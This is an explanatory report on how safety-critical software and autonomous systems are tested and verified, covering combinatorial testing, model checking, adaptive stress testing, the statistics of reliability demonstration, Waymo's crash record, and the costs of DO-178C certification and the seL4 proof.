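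Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different parameters appears together in at least one test. For example, some test must include fog and darkness, and some test must include darkness and a roundabout, but no test has to include all three. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and software tools usually produce sets of around 30.

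Evidence from real failures supports this huge reduction. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failure reports from several types of software and found that one or two conditions triggered most failures, and none needed more than six. Pairwise testing can therefore find many faults with few tests, but it gives little assurance about the rest. The British failure required six attributes in one flight plan. If each attribute had four equally likely values, a test chosen at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of containing that combination, and a set of 30 such tests would have less than a 1% chance. Covering every combination of six values would take at least 4,096 tests.

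Engineers can extend the method to combinations of three or more values where the danger justifies it, but they still have to choose the parameters and their values. If "object in the door" had the values "none", "hand", "bag" and "wheelchair", testers could run every combination and never try a drawstring. The order and timing of events are also awkward to express as a list of values. To reproduce what happened on Qantas 72, testers would have to include the gap between sensor spikes as a parameter.

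### A test needs a definition of failure

A test also needs a way to decide whether the system passed. This is hard for a robot, which can keep running and reach its destination but still break a speed limit on the way. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, using robots and other autonomous systems their team had tested at Carnegie Mellon University. The team tested more than 25 systems over ten years, and most had no testable safety specification in their design documents.

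One team used robustness testing, which gives software unexpected inputs to see how it responds. They recorded the messages inside a system during a normal run, then replayed them with some values changed. They looked for crashes and for broken invariants, which are rules that must always hold, such as a maximum speed.

One system, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 bugs in the vehicle, including 22 that testers would have missed if they had watched only for crashes, because those bugs were found only by a program that checked the invariants. In four open-source systems, where the testers had to take the rules from online documentation, invariants accounted for 9 of the 34 bugs. The difference may be due to the ground vehicle's better specification, which gave the testers more rules to check. However, the open-source systems may also have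 crashed more often, and their bug counts were estimated in a different way, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some of the faults were elementary. Several systems broke their speed limits when they received a negative speed, probably because a check that a number is below 5 also accepts minus 50. The ArduPilot drone software applied its speed limit separately to two directions, so with a limit of 10, a drone moving at 8 in each direction would pass both checks while travelling at about 11.3. This fault appeared even with normal inputs. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows a robot arm that spun dangerously after a command to move a joint to an angle of infinity.

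Finding a fault before release did not always prevent the damage. The team told one developer that a robot's arm could strike the robot's own body. The developer did not fix the fault, and the collision later happened in use and wrecked the tool on the end of the arm.

Simple invariants like these are easy to write, and the Carnegie Mellon team derived some even for systems that had no safety specification. They cover limits that apply everywhere, but do not establish whether a robot has correctly recognised a person or what it should do when two rules conflict.

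### Checking every state of a model

Programs often run several processes at once, and some faults depend on the order in which the computer interleaves their steps. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Each test run follows only one of these orders, so testing may never reach the one that causes a fault.

In model checking, a form of formal verification, engineers describe the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and write down a property that must always hold, such as "the program never gets stuck". A computer then works through every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that leads there, which makes the fault much easier to understand than one that appears once in a thousand tests.

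In 1997, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA used the technique on Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without instructions from the ground. They translated part of the program that executes plans into a simplified model and checked it with a tool called SPIN. As they reported in 2000, they found five concurrency errors (errors in how simultaneous processes interact), and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

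In one of these errors, a process checks for new work, finds none, and goes to sleep until another process signals it. If the signal arrives after the check but before the process is asleep, nothing is waiting to receive it. The process then sleeps indefinitely, and anything that depends on it stops too.

The developers corrected the errors the team had found. In May 1999, while Remote Agent was controlling the spacecraft, it deadlocked, with two processes each waiting for the other. The fault had the same structure as one of the five found in 1997, but it was in a neighbouring part of the program, which the first check had not covered. Extensive ground testing had not revealed it either. After the failure, a second team quickly found the error using model checking.

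The spacecraft later suffered a fault of the kind the checkers had predicted, which is strong evidence that model checking finds real faults that testing misses. The case also shows how narrow a proof can be, since the result applied only to the modelled code and nobody had searched the rest of the program for the same pattern. Such a search is a sensible part of closing any edge case.

Engineers have to simplify because the number of possible states grows so quickly with the number of variables. Thirty on/off variables have more than a billion combinations. When a system is too complex to verify formally, Leahy and colleagues describe one option as verifying a simplified model that keeps the characteristics relevant to the requirements. The check will miss a fault if the simplification removes the detail that causes it.

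The relevant part of the Yokohama train's control system was small enough to check with little simplification. It can be described by five variables with two values each: whether each of the two direction cables was live, which direction the controller had stored, which direction the train had been ordered to take, and whether there was a command to apply power. These have 32 combinations, one of which sends the train the wrong way. A model checker would have found that combination at once if the engineer had included broken cables in the model. If the engineer had assumed that the cables always matched the order, the check would have found no fault.

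### Searching for the likeliest failure

A simulator can run a complete system through long sequences of events, which is useful when the system is too complicated for a model checker. Failures in a good system are rare, so if ordinary conditions were simulated at random, nearly all the runs would be uneventful. A guided search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next.

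Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In a simulated street, an event might be a small error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. Call the events x₁ to xₙ, and let p(xₜ) be the probability of each one given what has happened so far. The search tries to make

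log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

as large as possible, subject to the run ending in failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best result is the likeliest path to an accident. The search program earns a higher score for likelier events and a large penalty if the run ends safely, and it learns from the scores which disturbances to try.

The emphasis on probability keeps the results useful. Any car will hit a pedestrian who leaps in front of it at the last moment. Suppose this happens in one crossing in a million, and the car also hits a pedestrian after three modest sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 50. Together the errors have a probability of one in 125,000, so the search ranks this failure higher, and it exposes a problem that engineers can fix.

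Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They found that guiding the search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, turned up collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and took fewer simulator runs. If engineers define failure as any contact, the search can return many cases in which a pedestrian walks into the side of a car, and the engineers then have to rewrite the definition to exclude them.

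Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but does not estimate how often the system fails. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed that problem in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around a test vehicle to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and left uneventful moments out of the training. This made crashes far more common than on a real road, so the researchers corrected the crash rate using importance sampling. If a simulation makes a sudden lane change 1,000 times more frequent than in real traffic, each crash that follows from one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The team reported that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on tracks, adding simulated traffic to what it sensed.

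That was a large gain, but it came from repeating dangerous behaviour that the simulation could already produce. The correction depends on the accuracy of probabilities taken from recorded driving. If sudden lane changes are twice as common on the road as in the recordings, the estimated rate of crashes of that type will be about half the true rate. The estimate also leaves out any behaviour absent from the simulation.

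Guided search in simulation can find sequences of events that no engineer imagined, but only by combining elements that someone put into the simulator. It might find that a cyclist, low sun and a parked van together cause a collision, but it will not produce a fallen power line if the simulator cannot represent one. Koopman's slides describe simulation and closed-course testing as methods that only test "things you have thought of", which is a little too strong for guided search.

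### Generated scenarios and records of rare events

Researchers have tried to generate more varied test scenarios automatically. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios for automated driving. Most methods drew on recorded traffic, optimised a score, combined standard elements or relied on experts, while very few chose scenarios purely at random. The methods based on recordings and optimisation focused more on moving road users than on factors such as road layout and weather. The review concluded that the scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448, which include covering the whole operating domain and foreseeable misuse.

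Language models, a newer source of scenarios, can generate situations from a written description. Hodge and colleagues tested this with two models small enough to run on a laptop. One generated layouts for a simulated robot and the other criticised them. After each simulation, the program prompted the first model for either layouts similar to one that had caused trouble or something new.

The robot had learned over 15 million training scenarios to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The researchers compared 512 layouts from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran every layout 50 times. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs with the two sets of random layouts, and less often with those from the language models. In the worst case, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot had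 89 collisions in 50 runs.

The results behind the average were mixed. The robot's typical score was higher on the generated layouts than on the random ones, but the generated set also had more extreme failures. According to the description of the worst layout, a revision had thinned out the obstacles near the start to reduce crashes, which suggests that the criticism step sometimes made a test easier. The experiment is evidence that language models can find some severe cases, at least in a simple room with stationary obstacles. It compared them only with random generation, so it does not show whether they do better than adaptive stress testing.

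Developers also collect rare events from real roads. In 2025, Waymo released a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Several responses to such a situation may be reasonable, so checking whether a system copies the human driver can be a poor test. The dataset therefore includes people's ratings of alternative paths, and developers can score a system's planned path against them. Recorded events include real details that nobody would have thought to put in a simulator. However, a system that handles all 4,021 segments may still fail in a situation the dataset doesn't include.

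Recordings chosen for their rarity also distort estimates of how often situations occur, which guided search and ISO 21448 both require. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, proposed estimating these frequencies from customers' cars by converting each drive into a compact description of manoeuvres, speeds and distances. They argue that only cars in ordinary use can provide a representative sample. Their 2024 paper set out a plan with a worked example, but left open how to represent the dependencies among all the variables.

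Even with better frequency estimates, manufacturers would have to decide when to stop searching for edge cases. ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but Birkemeyer and colleagues found that it has no measure of how many hazardous situations remain or how often they occur. They concluded that it is unclear to manufacturers when they can release an automated vehicle with an acceptable level of risk.

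## Can test hours or miles show that the remaining edge cases are rare enough?

One way to estimate the danger from unknown hazards is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. Unlike hazard analysis and simulation, this can reveal edge cases that nobody imagined, but it requires a lot of testing.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate r, per hour or per mile, and its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through an exposure T without failing is e^(−rT). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below r need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

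e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, T is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if one failure occurs during the test, and to 6.3 if two occur.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that testing cannot feasibly show that life-critical software is reliable enough. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. They calculated that 10,000 copies on test would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

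Butler and Finelli also considered whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the test. "Reliability growth" models use a program's past failures to predict how reliable it will be after repair. They fitted such a model to bug data from six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Even then, the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

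In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. If you know nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you should give it even odds of surviving another 1,000. On the same basis, you would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to give it even odds of surviving another billion.

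Readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect. They added that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and detects failures.

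### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, did the same calculation for cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

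That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for more demanding questions and for less severe outcomes:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
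| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test also has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. This still holds for deaths, but a commercial service can drive far more miles after release than any test fleet could before it.

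### A million kinds of surprise

The formula covers how often a system fails, but not how quickly repairs will make it safer, which depends on how many different kinds of situation cause the failures.

Two driverless fleets might each meet a situation they cannot handle once every 100,000 miles on average. In fleet A, these situations are of a thousand kinds, each met once in 100 million miles, while in fleet B they are of a million kinds, each met once in 100 billion miles. Each fleet drives 100 million miles, and its engineers permanently fix every kind it meets.

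Fleet A will have met about 630 of its thousand kinds of surprise, so its rate of surprises falls by 63%. Fleet B will have met about a thousand of its million kinds. Its engineers have done more repair work than fleet A's, but its rate falls by only 0.1%, to one surprise every 100,100 miles. Fleet B has what statisticians call a heavy tail, because much of its total risk comes from events that are individually very rare. If one surprise in a thousand killed someone, fleet B would have about the same death rate as human drivers, and fixing cases one at a time would hardly reduce it.

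These numbers are invented, but software can behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running. They also analysed tests of a command and control program. By the 40th failure, the program had run in testing for 22 times the expected time to its next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times.

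Developers can get some idea of which fleet theirs resembles by checking whether surprises repeat. If nobody fixed anything, about 370 of fleet A's first thousand surprises would repeat an earlier kind. Fleet B would probably have one repeat or none. A developer in fleet B's position would do better with measures that don't depend on recognising the situation, such as a narrower operating domain or a fallback that slows the car whenever sensor readings conflict.

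### What survives a software update

The 3/r rule applies only if the system and its use stay the same. Strigini made this point about the RAND calculation in a message that Jones (2025) quoted in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Every fix changes the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could increase the failure rate. Anyone relying on observation alone would have to run the new version for a long time to rule out such an increase.

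In the British flight-planning failure, for example, some of the millions of plans that FPRSA-R had already handled predated the 2021 rewrite, so they were poor evidence about the new version.

Some evidence gathered before a software update is still useful afterwards. Engineers can replay recorded situations through the new software. Measurements of how often other drivers run red lights remain valid because they don't depend on the software. Experience with a component that the update did not touch is also still useful if the component is well isolated from the rest, which is one reason Littlewood and Strigini favour safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the main controls. Changes to a neural network are harder to isolate because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fix.

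A developer's record with earlier updates also provides some evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its past results: after n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If updates are similar enough to be treated alike, 18 good ones in a row justify 95% confidence in the 19th. That is useful, but a 5% chance of a bad update is very large compared with the aviation target.

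Developers still have reason to update their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect.

### Starting with a reason for confidence

Regulators certify airliners without testing them for 342,000 years. They rely on a close examination of how engineers designed and built the aircraft. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine that examination with a realistic amount of testing.

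Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers are 95% sure, before testing, that a system contains no relevant faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours. Someone with no prior information would give it only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting that long.

The method is conservative because it assumes the least favourable failure rate in the 5% of cases where the engineers are wrong. If that rate were very high, the test would probably have exposed it, and if it were very low, the system would probably survive the next 10n hours anyway. The worst value lies in between. For a failure rate r, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is

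0.05 × (e^(−rn) − e^(−11rn)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−rn))

which is never more than about 3.6%, whatever r is.

Most of that assurance existed before the test. Engineers who are 95% sure that a system has no faults already believe there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever fail, and the test reduced this only to 3.6% for the period. The method therefore depends on whether the 95% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence that software has no faults, but complained that the profession had collected little hard data on how well those practices work. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand learned components well enough to justify such confidence. This makes the method much easier to apply to a conventional flight computer than to a robotaxi.

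A manufacturer can also gather the evidence for a fleet's whole lifetime in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a small fleet might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing could support given the prior confidence. Each year without a failure then supports a larger fleet the next year. They call this bootstrapping, and agree with its critic Philip Koopman that it exposes the earliest users to more risk. It also depends on having no failures, but a large road fleet will certainly have crashes.

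### Easier targets

Developers of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers, which is a much easier standard to meet than the one for airliners. At an average speed of 30 mph, the US road death rate is about one death per three million hours of driving, more than 300 times the aviation target.

The public may not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths. They think it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. A target 100 times better would raise the 275 million miles without a death to 27.5 billion.

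Another way to reduce the mileage is to count injuries or crashes instead of deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the evidence accumulates about 70 times as fast. But this works only if deaths fall in proportion to injuries. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would kill just as many people if each of its injury crashes were five times as likely to be fatal. There is some reason to expect fewer deaths than that, because driverless cars are never drunk and their designers can make them obey speed limits, but only a count of deaths can confirm it.

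### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence of this kind in these sources comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

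| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals in charts, so the intervals here are recalculated from the counts with an exact Poisson method that treats the human rate as known. Waymo's intervals also allow for uncertainty in the human data, but this makes little difference because people drive so many more miles.

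Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It counts every crash in which its vehicle made contact and was not parked, regardless of fault.

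Waymo raises the human injury-crash figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

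The choice of human benchmark makes more difference. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and does not adjust for time of day. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says the mileage data needed are hard to obtain. In a partial comparison over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

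Waymo carried out the main analysis itself, and its researchers helped develop the benchmarks. Their papers passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the NHTSA identifier of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, although they must rely on Waymo for the mileage. The serious-injury figure is the most easily changed because it is based on a count of only three. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when it cannot obtain a police report in time, and reclassifying a few of these crashes could double the count. Even a count of six would be about 90% below the human figure.

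This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same streets. The total reflects edge cases that nobody has identified, as often as they occur in those cities. It also reflects the work of Waymo's remote staff, who give the cars extra information in difficult or unusual situations, so the record describes the whole service and not only the software.

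### What the average leaves open

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 95% confidence threshold of 275 million miles. The national rate is also a rough guide because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

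However, a clear result may not be far away. The 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's table are the distance needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement. If the death rate for Waymo's cars were 80% below the national rate, there would be about an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers within 580 million miles. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

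The totals also combine many software releases, which makes a recent change hard to see. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 220 million miles, using data through March. If the injury rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only to 79%. A smaller increase could easily leave the rounded figure unchanged. Waymo says it judges each new release by a separate safety process before deployment and uses the crash record as a later check on that process.

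New driving conditions raise a similar problem. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. Good results there are a reason to expect good results in a similar area, but they provide little evidence about driving on ice.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a specific fault, such as those behind Waymo's recalls. If a car drives past a road-closure sign and hits nothing, the trip adds to the fleet's mileage but not to its crash count. Even if the whole fleet did this every day, the fault would not show up in the crash rate until it caused a crash.

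## What has this work cost in conventional safety-critical software?

Producing the evidence that regulators examine before they certify an airliner's software usually takes much more work than writing the software. Aviation has long paid for such evidence, and the makers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have published an unusually detailed breakdown of what theirs cost.

### Five levels of aircraft software

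Most aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178. The current version, DO-178C, appeared in 2012 and kept the criticality levels of its predecessor, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. A program's level depends on the worst thing its failure could do to the aircraft. *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) lists the levels alongside the failure rates in aircraft regulations. The productivity figures in the last column come from a 2009 report on aircraft radios, reproduced in betterembsw's *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018).

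| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Failures per flight hour | Lines of code per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 to 12 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink greatly, or a few occupants may die | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 8 to 20 |
| C | Major: the crew has significantly more to do, and people may be hurt | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 15 to 40 |
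| D | Minor: the crew copes easily, for example by changing the flight plan | Above 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 64 |
| E | None | No limit | No figure |

The failure rates apply to the aircraft's systems, and testing cannot show that a program meets the strictest of them. DO-178C therefore requires more evidence at the higher levels. It sets 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A, and at level A someone other than the author must check 30 of them.

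At these rates and 220 working days a year, a 10,000-line program would take 4 to 15 person-years at level A and less than two at level D. These are rough figures. Solcept, an engineering company that has compared several such estimates, notes that the radio report relies on "industry averages" from an unknown source. The table implies that moving from level D to level B triples the work, but Solcept also cites two estimates by the consultant V. Hilderman that put the increase at 30% and 50%.

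### Where the effort goes

Verification and validation drive 75% of the cost of developing software for airliners, according to Brat, in *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, an account of research at NASA. Brat attributes this mostly to the standard's reliance on testing, and to MC/DC, which requires tests in which each condition alone changes the outcome. The paper gives no data behind the percentage, but evidence from manufacturers points the same way. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked on software for the NH90 military helicopter, report that its legally binding approval process accounts for most of the development effort and cost. At the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, certification came to cost more than product development for the first time, as reported in Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*

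Some of the effort goes into traceability, linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, such as the one about duplicate names in the British flight-planning software, or backwards to find code that isn't tied to any requirement. In an exercise Brat describes, NASA researchers checked a simulated airliner's guidance system against 20 requirements. They verified 17 and found that the other three described behaviour the design model did not contain.

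Kesseler and van de Sluis describe the rest of the work from their own project, which included level A software. They were building a unit that passes readings such as pitch and roll to the cockpit displays. A separate team did the verification, and its leader could bypass the project and go directly to company management. The engineers planned to run every test twice, first with extra code to measure coverage and then without it, to check that the measuring had not changed the results. They also had to verify their tools, and they found that the supplier of a commercial code checker did not track versions adequately, although it had been selling the tool to hundreds of customers for at least five years.

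All this was harder because the customer was still designing the aircraft and asked for about 150 changes to the requirements while the programmers worked. To keep up, the company moved its verification staff into development and delivered four early versions. Pilots tried these versions, and their feedback improved the requirements, but all the formal verification still had to be done. Kesseler and van de Sluis could not tell how much of the time saved would be lost in certification.

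Engineers could save money by finding mistakes sooner. Brat estimates that 80 to 90% of faults enter a program before testing starts, but that developers catch 96% of them during testing, when repairs may mean redesign. Airbus and Dassault-Aviation have replaced some tests of individual program units with mathematical proof. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a 2016 study by Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that this cut maintenance costs significantly, because engineers could rerun the proofs after a change instead of rewriting and repeating tests.

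The same study concluded that aircraft software is expensive but relatively free of errors. It also cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who said in 2013 that every software incident in commercial aviation up to then had involved a component that met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. If Rushby was right, the industry's spending had nearly eliminated coding mistakes as a cause of incidents but had been much less effective against incorrect requirements.

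### What a proof cost: seL4

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so one mistake in it can damage everything that runs on top. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel behaves only in ways its specification allows. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including the proof, took about 25 person-years.

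A slightly lower total, 22.7 person-years, appears in the breakdown by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the detailed design meets the specification | 8 |
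| Proving that the C code matches the design | 3 |

The team spent about nine times as long on the proof and its tools as on the kernel. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code tested for zero. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes to the specification and design, roughly half of them to correct mistakes.

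Published costs for seL4 range from under $400 to about $700 per line. The higher figure comes from Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, and the lower one from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post that draws on the 2014 article. According to the post, the lower figure leaves out one-off investment in tools, which would neatly explain the gap. But the 2014 article's figure of $362 covers all 22.7 person-years, including the nine spent on tools. The difference shows up when each cost is divided by the effort it covers:

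| Source | Effort counted | Cost per line | Cost per line for each person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | 25 person-years, the whole project | About $700 | $28 |
| Klein | 12 person-years, the kernel's own proof | Under $350 | $29 |
| Klein and colleagues | 22.7 person-years, kernel, proof and tools | $362 | $16 |
| Klein and colleagues | 8 person-years, estimate for a similar new kernel | $127 | $16 |

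For 8,700 lines, a cost of $700 per line implies about $244,000 per person-year, and $362 per line implies about $139,000. The amount of work is nearly the same in both accounts, but the labour rates differ, perhaps because of overheads or exchange rates.

Both compare seL4's cost with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional software evaluated to level 6 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, compared with $6.1 million or $3.1 million on the team's own figures. The blog post traces a figure of $1,000 to an estimate made around 2006 by Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance kernel. That estimate included evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures do not. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, but points out that the conventional process checks the link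 between design and code by testing and inspection rather than proof.

The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that proving a small program correct need not cost more than using the most rigorous conventional methods. Aviation's productivity figures are consistent with this. Building seL4 in eight person-years would mean writing about five lines per person per day, which is within aviation's range for level A software, though the original project averaged fewer than two.

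The effort needed to re-prove the kernel after a change depends less on the number of new lines than on how many other parts rely on what changed. Klein and colleagues added a self-contained system call that took a day to write and about a week to verify. Adding a new kind of access permission changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke rules that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. They also report that the proved code no longer needed bug fixes, which are otherwise a common kind of change.

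A small proved program can also constrain a much larger unproved one. In 2013 security specialists working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, and gained enough control to crash or divert it. Boeing engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on the proved kernel seL4 and confined the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, to an isolated compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 during which the attackers already controlled that compartment. They could not escape it, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. Most of the helicopter's software remained unproved. The proof covers the separation between programs, so it would not stop the flight software from choosing a dangerous course.

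### A metro, a spacecraft and a reactor

Paris opened the driverless line 14 of its Metro in 1998. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers start with a formal specification and turn it into code step by step, proving each step. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported in 2006 that the engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, from which tools produced 86,000 lines of Ada. A computer found about 92% of the 27,800 required proofs automatically, and people spent about seven months of work on the rest. Matra skipped unit testing, and Abrial reported that no bugs had been found in the proved software since.

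Seven person-months is far less than seL4's 11 person-years, and for ten times as much code. But it covers only the proofs that needed human help, not the work of writing 115,000 lines in a form that suited the prover. Kernels are also unusually hard to prove correct because, as Klein explains, they lack the clean internal divisions that would let engineers verify one part at a time.

NASA kept errors rare in the Space Shuttle's main flight software through intensive review and testing, without a full proof. The software had about 420,000 lines, plus another 1.4 million for building, testing and simulation, and about 275 people worked on it, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). After each delivery, NASA spent six to nine months on its own checks before the software flew. Charles Fishman, writing in *Fast Company* in 1996, put the group's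 budget at $35 million a year, or about $83 per line a year. He counted 17 errors in the last 11 versions.

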